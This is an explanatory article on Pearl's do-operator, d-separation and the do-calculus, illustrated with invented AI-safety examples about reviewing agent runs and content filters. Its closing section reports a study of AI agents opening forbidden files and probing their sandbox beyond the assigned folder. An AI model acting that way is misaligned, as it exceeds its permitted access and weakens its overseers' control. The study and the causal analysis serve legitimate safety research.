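# Intervention and conditioning in AI safety: Pearl's do-operator and do-calculus

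## Observing and intervening, and the notation that separates them

Causal inference is the part of statistics and computer science that studies what would happen if someone changed something, and how far existing data can answer such questions. It rests on the distinction between observing that a variable has some value and setting the variable to that value. A low barometer reading is good evidence that a storm is coming, but not if someone has forced the needle down by hand.

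Conditioning is probability theory's standard way of taking in new information. It restricts attention to the cases in which a variable X turned out to have the value x, and the resulting distribution of another variable Y is written P(Y | X = x). An intervention sets X to x from outside, regardless of what would normally have determined it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the do-operator to represent interventions, writing P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of Y after someone has set X to x. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013, though the paper dates from 1994) uses a barometer to illustrate the difference. Conditioning treats reading the barometer and setting it as the same evidence, although setting it gives no reason to prepare for a storm.

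The idea is older than the notation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) recounts that economists in the 1940s and 1950s already represented a policy by changing one equation in a system, and that Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called this operation "wiping out" in 1960. Pearl credited a 1991 lecture by Peter Spirtes with showing how the same operation looks on a diagram.

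The difference between observing and intervening matters in practice for AI safety because much of the evidence about AI systems is records of how they behaved, while developers have to decide whether to change something, such as adding a monitor, switching off a component or altering a training rule. Such records can be misleading about the effect of a change, sometimes even about its direction.

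### A worked example: reviewing an agent's runs

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. Staff review some of the agent's runs as they happen and can step in. Risky runs, such as those where the agent can access live customer data, make up 30% of the total, and the rest are routine. Staff review 80% of the risky runs and 10% of the routine ones. An incident, such as a deleted database, occurs in 20% of unreviewed risky runs and 10% of reviewed ones. For routine runs, the rates are 2% and 1%. The numbers are invented, and in this example review halves the incident rate in both kinds of run.

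In 10,000 runs the company's records would look like this:

| | Runs | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, reviewed | 2,400 | 240 | 10% |
| Risky, unreviewed | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Routine, reviewed | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Routine, unreviewed | 6,300 | 126 | 2% |
| All reviewed | 3,100 | 247 | 8.0% |
| All unreviewed | 6,900 | 246 | 3.6% |

Reviewing every run would produce half as many incidents as reviewing none. If staff reviewed everything, 3,000 risky runs would go wrong at 10% and 7,000 routine runs at 1%, which makes 370 incidents, or 3.7%. If they reviewed nothing, there would be 600 + 140 = 740 incidents, or 7.4%. The last two rows suggest the opposite, because the reviewed runs in the records went wrong more than twice as often as the unreviewed ones. An analyst who saw only those rows might propose ending review to save money.

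The two calculations use the same incident rates and differ only in how they weight them. Let Z = 1 stand for a risky run, X = 1 for a reviewed run and Y = 1 for an incident. Then

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) P(Z = z | X = 1) = 0.10 × 0.774 + 0.01 × 0.226 ≈ 0.080

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) P(Z = z) = 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.037

Conditioning on review uses the mix of runs that staff happened to pick, 77% of them risky. The intervention uses the mix in all runs, 30% risky, because a rule of reviewing everything picks nothing. (Among unreviewed runs only 9% are risky, which is why they look so safe.)

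The second line is an instance of the adjustment formula. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives it for this arrangement, in which a third variable affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. He warns that with these three variables, no pattern in the data could confirm or refute the assumption that Z is the only thing affecting both. If staff also picked runs on an unrecorded hunch that helped predict the outcome, the formula would give a wrong answer and nothing in the table would show it. The do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do, determines in general which effects one can work out from records.

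Selection can also make a measure look better than it is. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in that population develops only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Among those who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. If everybody took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest, and the doctors have mostly given it to resistant patients.

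### Graphs, equations and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. The review example has three arrows: from risk to review (Z → X), from risk to incident (Z → Y) and from review to incident (X → Y). A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

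A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, the model has outside variables, which factors beyond the model determine and which have a probability distribution, and inside variables, each of which has a function giving its value from its parents and from outside variables. For the company, let U_Z, U_X and U_Y be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Then:

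- Z = 1 if U_Z is below 0.3, and otherwise 0.
- X = 1 if U_X is below 0.8 in a risky run, or below 0.1 in a routine one, and otherwise 0.
- Y = 1 if U_Y is below the incident rate for that combination of risk and review (0.20, 0.10, 0.02 or 0.01), and otherwise 0.

The outside numbers stand for everything the model leaves out, such as who was on shift or how the agent worded a command. All the percentages in the table follow from these three lines.

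*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines do(X = x) as replacing the function for X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered model. On the graph, this replacement deletes the arrows into X. Here it deletes the arrow from risk to review and keeps the arrows into Y.

Makhija (2026) points out in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* that deleting arrows and replacing equations are not quite the same operation, though textbooks often present them as one. The interventions "review everything" and "review nothing" delete the same arrow, and only the equations record which value was set. Makhija proves, with a formal version in the proof checker Lean, that the two operations remove the same dependencies. Replacing the equation and then drawing the graph gives the same result as drawing the graph and then deleting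 the arrows. His small example is a chain A → B → C in which B is A plus some noise and C is twice B. Under do(B = 7), C becomes 14 and A keeps its value.

The same step has a third form, in terms of probabilities. The joint distribution of the variables in a causal graph factorises, meaning that it is a product with one term for each variable given its parents, provided that the outside variables are independent of one another. For the company:

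P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)

Under do(X = 1) the middle term drops out, leaving P(z) P(y | X = 1, z) for reviewed runs and zero for unreviewed ones. Risky, reviewed runs that end in an incident make up 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.4% of runs today, and would make up 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% if staff reviewed everything. In this formalism, seeing and doing differ only in the divisor. The intervention divides the old figure by P(x given its parents), which here is 0.8, the chance that a run of this kind gets a review, while conditioning on X = 1 divides it by P(x), which is 0.31, the share of all runs that get one.

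Several facts follow, which Pearl listed in the 1994 paper. An intervention can change only the descendants of the variable it sets. A reviewed run is risky with probability 77%, but P(Z = 1 | do(X = 1)) is still 30%, because reviewing a run does not make it risky. Once the parents of X are known, how X got its value does not matter. Among risky runs, the incident rate under review is 10% whether staff chose to review the run or the rule forced them to. Conditioning on X and intervening on X give the same distribution for Y whenever X carries no information about Y through X's parents.

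Randomisation brings about that last condition by design. Suppose a lottery selects 10% of all the company's runs for review, regardless of risk, and staff also flag some risky runs for review. Routine runs are reviewed only if the lottery selects them. This reproduces the table exactly. Of 10,000 runs, the lottery selects 1,000, of which 300 are risky and 700 routine, and these produce 30 + 7 = 37 incidents. The resulting rate of 3.7% is the answer for do(X = 1), and it comes directly from the records of the selected runs, with no adjustment and no record of which runs were risky.

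### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether two variables vary together depends on the paths between them in the graph and which variables the analyst conditions on. Three small patterns cover every case.

In **review ← risk → incident**, risk is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. If nobody reads the reviewers' reports, review has no effect on incidents, and the graph has no arrow from review to incident. Reviewed runs would still have incidents in 15.9% of cases and unreviewed runs in 3.6%, only because staff review risky runs more often. Conditioning on risk removes the association, since the incident rate is 20% in risky runs and 2% in routine runs, whether or not they are reviewed.

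Now suppose that review prevents incidents only by halting runs. Reviewers halt half of the runs they watch, chosen without regard to what was about to happen, and a halted run causes no incident. This reproduces the 10% and 1% incident rates of the original example. Halting is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another (review → halt → incident). Among risky runs that nobody halted, the incident rate is 20% with or without a reviewer. Conditioning on the mediator therefore hides the entire effect of review, and an analyst who controlled for halting would wrongly report that reviewers achieve nothing.

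**Lottery → review ← risk.** Review is a collider, a common effect of two variables. The lottery is independent of risk, so 30% of runs are risky whether or not it draws them. Among reviewed runs, 30% of those the lottery drew are risky, but all of those it did not draw are risky, since nothing else could have got them reviewed. Selecting cases by the value of a collider creates an association between its causes. This is easy to overlook because the selection often happens before the analyst sees any data, for instance when a company keeps logs only for reviewed runs.

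A confounder or mediator thus lets association through until we condition on it, while a collider blocks association until we condition on it. The general test is d-separation (the d is for "directed"). A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a mediator or common cause that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, S d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every distribution that the graph can produce. In the review example, there are two paths from X to Y, the direct arrow and the path through Z. Conditioning on Z blocks the path through Z and leaves the direct arrow open, which is why comparing cases with the same value of Z gave the right answer.

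A variable's label depends on its position in a given path. For example, review is a collider between the lottery and risk, but a mediator between the lottery and incidents.

Mediators also make "the effect" of review ambiguous. The total effect is the difference between do(X = 1) and do(X = 0) when everything downstream can respond. Among risky runs, it is a fall from 20% to 10%. A direct effect is what remains when the mediator does not respond, and Pearl distinguishes two kinds. For the controlled direct effect, the mediator is set to the same value in every run. For the natural direct effect, it is held at the value it would have had in each run without review. If review works only by halting runs, both direct effects are zero.

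Suppose instead that reviewers halt only a fifth of risky runs, and that their comments reduce the incident rate in the rest from 20% to 12.5%. The overall incident rate falls to 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%, so the total effect is the same 10 points as before. The natural direct effect, with no runs halted, is a fall of 7.5 points. The natural indirect effect, with a fifth of runs halted but no comments, is a fall from 20% to 16%, or 4 points. The two effects add up to 11.5 points, more than the total effect, because comments would have prevented some of the incidents that halting prevents. A claim that some share of an effect "goes through" a mediator is therefore incomplete unless it includes the comparison used to calculate that share.

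### Fixing a value and altering a mechanism

"Review everything" replaces the equation for X with a constant. Most real policies change the equation less drastically. The company might tell staff to review every risky run and leave the lottery for routine ones as it is, so review would still depend on risk, but by a different rule. In 10,000 runs, this adds 600 reviews and cuts incidents from 493 to 433. Reviewing everything adds 6,900 reviews and cuts incidents to 370. The first policy therefore achieves nearly half of the benefit with less than a tenth of the extra reviews, which a comparison limited to do(X = 1) and do(X = 0) would not show.

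A hard intervention fixes a variable's value and so cuts it off from its parents, while a soft intervention changes how the variable responds to its parents without cutting it off. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) compares knocking out a gene, which is a hard intervention, with silencing it, which turns its activity down and is soft. The terms vary somewhat between papers. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) lists "surgical", "ideal" and "structural" among the other names for hard interventions, and treats neither kind as more general. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define a soft intervention as any replacement of a variable's function by another, which makes a hard intervention the special case where the new function is a constant. They also define a wider class of interventions that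 edit the old function, for example by reversing its output. The narrower usage, in which a soft intervention keeps the dependence on the parents, is more useful for telling policies apart.

Either kind of intervention can be drawn on the graph as an extra parent of X. Pearl treats this parent as a switch that is set to "idle" in normal operation and to other values when someone intervenes. Conditioning on the switch's position then gives the same result as the do-operator, so ordinary conditional probability can represent interventions. They need a separate notation because ordinary records contain only cases where the switch is idle. It is disputed whether a real action ever sets one such switch without directly changing any other variable.

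### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he labels association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). The review example includes a question at each level.

| Level | Question about the example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is an incident in a run that staff reviewed? | 8.0% |
| Intervention | How likely would an incident be if staff reviewed every run? | 3.7% |
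| Counterfactual | This risky run went unreviewed and caused an incident. Would review have prevented it? | Between 50% and 100% |

More data would not narrow the range in the last row. In the equations above, a single number U_Y determines whether a run goes wrong. If an unreviewed risky run caused an incident, its U_Y must have been below 0.20. Under review, the incident would still have happened if U_Y was below 0.10, which is true in half of these cases, so the probability that review would have prevented it is 50%. In a second model, each run has two independent outside numbers, one that matters if staff review the run and one that matters if they do not. The number that caused the incident then has no bearing on what would have happened under review, and the probability that review would have prevented it is 90%. Both models reproduce every figure in the company's records and make the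 same prediction for any experiment on review. No trial, however large, can distinguish them, because no run can be both reviewed and unreviewed.

Some counterfactual questions are easier. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the top level with the distribution of Y under do(X = x) among cases where X actually had a different value. For the company, that could be the incident rate that the reviewed runs would have had without review. The answer is 15.9% in both models, compared with the 8.0% that occurred, because the question concerns the average of a group whose mix of risk is on record. The single-run question is harder because its answer depends on how the outcomes with and without review are related within one run.

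Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues turned this into a theorem. For almost every structural causal model (the exceptions have measure zero), there are other models that match it on everything at a lower level but differ from it at a higher one. Records can still support causal conclusions when combined with assumptions about causes. The 3.7% came from records and the graph, which encodes such an assumption.

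### A neural network as a causal model

In most fields the equations of the structural causal model are unknown and researchers have to guess at the graph. A trained neural network is an unusual case, because its program is a list of such equations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small network of three steps:

H₁ = f₁(input), H₂ = f₂(H₁), output = f₃(H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are layers of activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. The input is the only outside variable, and it fully determines the inside variables, which are the layers and the output. Larger models have the same form with more layers. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes language models by the same recursion, in which each layer is a function of the one before.

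One network in Geiger and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. It computes the larger of two positive numbers a and b. It has three neurons, each of which applies a function called ReLU that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero:

N₁ = ReLU(a − b), N₂ = ReLU(b − a), N₃ = ReLU(a + b), output = ½(N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

For the inputs 5 and 3 the neurons have the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

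Suppose a researcher wants to know what N₁ does and collects runs in which it is zero. The network's output is correct in all of them, but this doesn't show that N₁ is idle, because N₁ is zero only when a is no larger than b, and the network doesn't need it for those inputs. If the researcher instead sets N₁ to zero, the network wrongly returns the average of the two numbers whenever a is larger than b. On the inputs 5 and 3, for example, the output is ½(0 + 0 + 8) = 4. The input has the same role here as risk had in the company example, because it determines both the activation and the correct answer. Observing a zero is therefore different from setting one, even when every equation in the network is known.

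The other kinds of intervention have direct counterparts too. Setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention. Adding 2 to N₁ on every input raises the output by 1. This is a soft intervention because N₁ still responds to a and b. Researchers can also copy a value from one run into another, a method called activation patching. For example, N₁ is 6 on the inputs 9 and 3. Copying that value into the run on 5 and 3 makes the output ½(6 + 0 + 8) = 7. For that run, the patch is a hard intervention, with the value taken from another input rather than chosen by hand.

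Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and manipulate every small part of a neural network with perfect accuracy, which nobody can do with the weather, an economy or a brain. They can even answer the kind of counterfactual question that the company could not, by feeding in the same input again, changing one activation and seeing what the output would have been. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless hold that counterfactual claims in research on language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two views are closer than they look, because rerunning the network settles a claim about a named neuron, but researchers usually want to make claims about something like honesty or refusal, and no equation in the network is labelled with that concept. They have to argue that some set of activations stands for the concept, and the network's graph, although complete,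 is not enough to show this.

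## Predicting what a content filter will do from usage records

Suppose a company has logs of many sessions, some with a strict content filter and some without, and wants to predict what would happen if it made the filter compulsory. The do-calculus is a method for finding out whether the logs are enough to answer this. The analyst starts with P(harm | do(filter)), the probability of harm if the filter were compulsory, and rewrites it step by step using a causal graph. If this leads to an expression without do, the company can calculate the effect from its logs.

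A causal quantity is identifiable if the graph and the available data determine it uniquely. Under Pearl's definition, any two structural causal models that share the graph and produce the same records must also agree on the quantity, even if their equations differ. An analyst can therefore check identifiability before collecting any data. To prove that the records are not enough to answer a question, the analyst only needs to find two models that fit the graph and the records but give different answers.

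### The three rules

In the rules below, X, Y, Z and W stand for separate sets of variables. Someone has set the variables in X, and the analyst has observed those in W. X and W may each be empty. Each rule has a d-separation condition, which the analyst checks on a copy of the graph with certain arrows deleted.

- Rule 1, inserting or deleting an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
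- Rule 2, exchanging an action and an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- Rule 3, inserting or deleting an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. Exception: a member of Z keeps its incoming arrows if it is an ancestor of something in W (in the graph without the arrows into X).

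Rule 1 lets an analyst ignore an observation that has no bearing on Y. It is ordinary d-separation applied to the graph that do(x) produces.

Rule 2 permits treating an action as an observation. With the arrows out of Z deleted, the only paths left between Z and Y are back-door paths, which start with an arrow into Z, such as a path through a common cause. If X and W block all of these paths, any remaining association between Z and Y comes from Z's effect on Y, so observing Z = z and setting Z = z lead to the same prediction for Y.

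Rule 3 permits dropping an action altogether. Deleting the arrows into Z leaves only paths from Z that start with an outgoing arrow. If X and W block these paths, setting Z makes no difference to Y.

The exception in Rule 3 prevents an analyst from wrongly deleting an action. Suppose that hostile users make a filter switch on and also cause harm, that the filter has no effect on harm, and that it writes a log entry whenever it runs. Normally, a log entry is a sign of a hostile user. If someone forces the filter on in every session, the entry carries no information about the user. Forcing the filter on therefore changes the probability of harm given a log entry, so deleting the action would give the wrong answer. The exception keeps the arrow from hostility to the filter, which leaves a path open from the filter through hostility to harm, so the condition for deleting the action fails.

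Huang and Valtorta show in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012, though the paper dates from 2006) that Rule 1 is unnecessary because it follows from Rules 2 and 3. Whenever Rule 1 applies, an analyst can use Rule 2 to turn the observation into an action and then use Rule 3 to delete the action.

### Back-door adjustment

In the example of the reviewed agent runs, risk (Z) affects both review (X) and incidents (Y), and review also affects incidents. The adjustment formula for this case takes three steps.

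1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). This is ordinary probability theory.
2. P(z | do(x)) = P(z), by Rule 3. Without the arrows into X, the only path between review and risk is X → Y ← Z, and the collider Y blocks it.
3. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z), by Rule 2. Without the arrows out of X, the only path between review and incidents is X ← Z → Y, and Z blocks it.

The result is P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z). This formula gives the earlier figures of 3.7% if staff review everything and 7.4% if they review nothing.

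The same derivation works for any set Z that meets the back-door criterion. No member of Z may be a descendant of X, and Z must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Adjusting for whether a reviewer halted the run would break the first condition, because halting is a consequence of review.

The back-door criterion can be met without recording every common cause. If staff choose runs by a risk score and by nothing else, recording the score is enough, even if unrecorded hunches and memories of past incidents influenced it, because every back-door path then passes through the score. Companies that want to learn from their own records can therefore use a written rule to decide which sessions get a safety measure, and log the rule's inputs.

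### A filter with an unrecorded confounder

Often the records include no variables that block the back-door paths. Suppose a company provides a language model to operators, the businesses that build products on it. Operators request a strict filter (X) more often when their users are hostile (U), but the company does not record whether users are hostile. The service that passes on the settings is unreliable, so the filter runs (M) in 90% of sessions where the operator requested it and in 10% of the others. These failures are unrelated to the users. The company records whether a session led to harm (Y).

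Half of all sessions involve hostile users. Operators request the filter in 80% of those sessions and in 20% of the rest. Hostile users cause harm in 40% of sessions without the filter and in 20% with it, and other users in 10% and 5%. The filter therefore halves harm in both groups. The company's records of 10,000 sessions look like this:

| | Sessions | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, ran | 4,500 | 765 | 17% |
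| Requested, did not run | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| Not requested, ran | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Not requested, did not run | 4,500 | 720 | 16% |
| All requested | 5,000 | 935 | 18.7% |
| All not requested | 5,000 | 760 | 15.2% |

Harm looks more common where operators requested the filter (18.7%) than where they did not (15.2%). Comparing sessions by whether the filter ran does not help much either. Harm occurred in 16.1% of the sessions where it ran and 17.8% of the others, so the filter seems nearly useless.

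The graph has the arrows X → M → Y, U → X and U → Y. The back-door path X ← U → Y is open and the company cannot adjust for U. But the graph contains no arrow from U to M, and no arrow from X to Y that bypasses M. The rules can exploit this:

1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) P(m | do(x)), by probability theory.
2. P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x), by Rule 2. Without the arrows out of X, the only path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M, and the collider Y blocks it.
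3. P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)), by Rule 2 used in reverse. Without the arrows into X and out of M, no path connects M and Y.
4. P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), by Rule 3. Without the arrows into X and M, X has no connection to anything.
5. P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′), by back-door adjustment. The only back-door path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y, and X blocks it.

The mark in x′ separates the values being summed over from the value x that the company would set. Together the steps give the front-door formula:

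P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The inner sum is the effect of running the filter. Among sessions with a request, 80% of users are hostile whether or not the filter ran, so the comparison of 17% with 34% is fair. The comparison of 8% with 16% among the other sessions is fair for the same reason. Each group makes up half of all sessions, so running the filter everywhere would give a harm rate of 0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 8% = 12.5%, and running it nowhere would give 0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 16% = 25%. The outer sum allows for the unreliable service:

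P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 12.5% + 0.1 × 25% = 13.75%

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.1 × 12.5% + 0.9 × 25% = 23.75%

These are the true values. Someone who could see U would get 13.75% by averaging the harm rates under a request, which are 22% for hostile users and 5.5% for the others. Requests lower the harm rate by 10 points, although in the raw records it is 3.5 points higher with a request than without one.

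The formula depends on the service being unreliable, because its failures in effect randomize whether the filter runs, though the company never intended this. If the filter ran exactly when operators requested it, the second and third rows of the table would be empty and there would be nothing to compare. The formal definitions of identifiability exclude such cases by assuming that every combination of recorded values has a positive probability.

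### When hostility also affects whether the filter runs

Now let the software take some account of who the user is. For hostile users, the filter runs every time an operator requests it and half of the time without a request. For other users, it runs half of the time on request and never without one. Overall it still runs in 90% of sessions with a request and 10% of those without, but the harm rates change:

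| | Sessions | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, ran | 4,500 | 825 | 18.3% |
| Requested, did not run | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Not requested, ran | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Not requested, did not run | 4,500 | 600 | 13.3% |

The front-door formula now gives 18.4% harm if all operators request the filter and 12.4% if none do. The true figures are 13.75% and 20%. An analyst who trusted the formula would report that requests raise harm by 6 points, when they actually lower it by 6.25. The comparison among sessions with a request is now biased, because all 500 of those where the filter did not run involved non-hostile users.

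The records don't show this. Any table of requests, running and harm, including this one, could have come from a company where the front-door assumptions hold, with some other hidden trait in place of hostility. At that company, 18.4% would be the right answer. So once the graph allows an arrow from the hidden variable to M, the same records are compatible with both 18.4% and 13.75%, and no formula can determine from them which is right.

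Whether the raw comparison is right depends on which variables the hidden cause links. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026) point out in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* that if it links only the mediator and the outcome, the effect is Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | x, m), which equals P(y | x). The raw comparison would therefore be right if hostility affected running and harm but not requests.

The simplest graph without a formula has two recorded variables, an arrow X → Y and a hidden common cause of both. The company would have this graph if it had not logged whether the filter ran. Bareinboim and colleagues use two small models with the same records to prove that no formula exists. In both, X copies a hidden coin flip, and Y = 1 in a quarter of the recorded cases with X = 1 and in four fifths of those with X = 0. In one model, Y also becomes 1 whenever X differs from the coin, which never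 happens in the records but happens half of the time when someone sets X. Under do(X = 1), the probability that Y = 1 is 5/8 in this model and 1/4 in the other.

In such cases, the records can still narrow the answer to a range. In the original filter example, 935 of 10,000 sessions had a request and ended in harm. If all operators requested the filter, the 5,000 sessions that now have no request could add between 0 and 5,000 cases of harm, so the harm rate would be between 9.35% and 59.35%. If no operator requested it, the rate would be between 7.6% and 57.6%. These ranges overlap so much that the company could not tell whether requesting the filter reduces harm.

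### What completeness and the causal hierarchy theorem promise

Pearl conjectured that the three rules were sufficient, meaning that whenever an effect is identifiable, some sequence of them removes every do. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved this in 2006, as did Huang and Valtorta independently. Huang and Valtorta showed that the rules, together with ordinary probability theory, can reproduce each step of an algorithm they had already proved complete. A companion paper, *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012; originally 2006), extended the result to effects within a subgroup, such as P(y | do(x), z).

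A finished proof of completeness does not make the right sequence easy to find. Imagine that an operator's region (W) determines the default on its sign-up form (Z), that the default influences whether it requests the filter (X), and that requests affect harm (Y) directly. One hidden factor affects both region and requests, and another affects both region and harm. No back-door set exists, because region is a collider between the hidden factors, and conditioning on it or on its descendant Z opens a path. Front-door adjustment fails too, for want of a mediator. Bareinboim and colleagues nevertheless derive a formula for this graph, which has the nickname "napkin". Rule 3 inserts do(z), since the default cannot matter once someone has set the request. Rule 2 then turns do(x) into an observation, and adjustment for W removes do(z):

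P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(x, y | z, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(x | z, w) P(w)

Any value of z gives the same answer.

The ID algorithm automates the search. It splits the graph into groups of variables connected by hidden common causes, solves for each group separately and combines the results, or returns a failure if no formula exists. For the original filter graph, it separates M from Y and returns the front-door formula. Lodato and colleagues note that the algorithm decides identifiability in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of variables.

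Whenever the ID algorithm fails, the cause involves a hedge, which is a pair of nested groups of variables tied together by hidden common causes. A published corollary held that an effect is identifiable only if no hedge exists for any subset of the variables being set and the outcomes. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, retracts this with a counterexample in which the effect of setting two variables together is identifiable, but the effect of setting one of them alone is not. A company might therefore be able to predict from its records the result of fixing two settings at once, but not the result of fixing only one of them.

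Completeness takes the analyst's graph as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the graph is right. The example of the second filter company shows how much a single missing arrow can matter. The theorem also concerns exact probabilities, so the sample may still be too small to estimate the formula well. Finally, the theorem covers only what follows from the graph. Pearl and Bareinboim write in *External Validity* (2014) that further assumptions, such as that all effects are linear or that a treatment never works in reverse, can make an effect estimable when the calculus finds no formula.

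The causal hierarchy theorem explains why the analyst has to supply a graph. For the step from records to interventions, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the theorem holds without exception, so every model has an alternative that produces the same records but different effects. If some recorded variable depends on another in the original model, the alternative can be a model in which one hidden variable determines everything and no recorded variable affects another. If none does, the alternative can contain such a dependence that leaves no trace in the records. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states the same result as a property of the map from models to records. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about effects the records leave out. Even with unlimited records of n yes-or-no variables, specifying the effects of interventions can take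 a number of additional bits that grows with n², about as many as it takes to write down a graph.

The theorem allows causal conclusions from records combined with a graph. It implies that some questions cannot be answered without a graph, but not that any particular question is one of them.

When no formula exists, the remaining options are to run an experiment or hold off. *CIVeX* (2026) builds this choice into software that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them. The software tests whether an action's effect is identifiable and returns a verdict of execute, reject, experiment or abstain. Evaluations of the system so far use artificial causal models, and the paper lists a study of real production logs as a next step.

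### Carrying an effect to another population

A company that has measured an effect on one platform will want to use the result on the next. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if researchers can determine it in a target population by combining observations of that population with experiments done only in a study population. They complain that researchers usually list threats to such generalisations but seldom state the assumptions that would justify them.

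They state the assumptions in a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node S pointing to each variable that may work differently in the two populations, because either its equation or its outside inputs differ. A variable without an S node works the same way in both. The effect is transportable if the do-calculus can rewrite P(y | do(x), s) so that no term contains both S and a do. The terms with a do then come from the experiment, and the terms with S come from observing the target. For total effects of the form P(y | do(x)), this condition is also necessary.

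The right formula depends on where S points, as three variants of the filter example show. Suppose the company has run a randomised trial on its first platform, and that this time it also recorded hostility. On a new platform, only 20% of users are hostile, and everything else is the same. S points to U, and the company should reweight the results for each kind of user by the new shares:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | do(x), u) P*(u)

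The star marks the new platform. Harm would be 0.2 × 22% + 0.8 × 5.5% = 8.8% with requests and 0.2 × 38% + 0.8 × 9.5% = 15.2% without them. The benefit shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.4.

Suppose the trial recorded a rudeness score instead of hostility, and scores are lower on the new platform. If its users are just as hostile but write more politely, the trial's 10-point effect still holds, and reweighting by score would be a mistake. If fewer of them are hostile, the effect changes, and reweighting by score doesn't fully correct for it, because the share of hostile users at each score has changed too. We can't tell from the scores alone which is true.

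Or the users may be the same while the settings service is worse, so that the filter runs in only 60% of sessions with a request. S now points to M. The company can keep what the trial showed about the filter itself and take the running rate from the new platform's logs:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) P*(m | x)

With requests everywhere, harm would be 0.6 × 12.5% + 0.4 × 25% = 17.5%, compared with 13.75% on the first platform. If S points to every variable, the company has to identify the effect from the new platform's records alone. The problem is harder when users change their behaviour in response to the filter, because the equation for harm itself may then change.

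### Records and experiments on AI systems

Estimates of this kind from records alone seem to be rare for AI systems, but a study of agents' own behaviour comes close. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, borrowed the design of medical cohort studies, which follow a group of people and record who smokes and who falls ill. They followed 200 agents built on nine models through the same 18 tasks in a sandbox, for 3,600 runs in all. An agent counted as curious if it opened a file in its task folder that it had been told it did not need, and as probing if it went beyond the assignment, for example by searching the system outside that folder. Agents were curious in 23% of runs and probing in 18%.

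After adjustment for the underlying model, the task and the number of commands so far, agents that had been curious earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of going on to probe (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If the association is causal, preventing curiosity would prevent about 25% of probing (5% to 38%). Jiang and Colditz suggest that limiting which files an agent can open could achieve this.

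That inference holds only if three variables block every back-door path, which is doubtful. Agents sample their outputs at random, so an early misreading of the task could lead the same agent both to open extra files and to search outside the folder. That misreading could not be detected from the model or the task. The paper's second study, of 106 agents doing data analysis, gives an idea of how large such variation is. In 19% of pairs of agents with the same model and task, one was right and the other wrong. Locking the files would also not remove whatever made the agent look for them. Jiang and Colditz have a good reason not to instruct agents to be curious, since an agent that complies shows obedience rather than curiosity. But they could have tested the proposed remedy directly by locking the extra files in a random half of the tasks.

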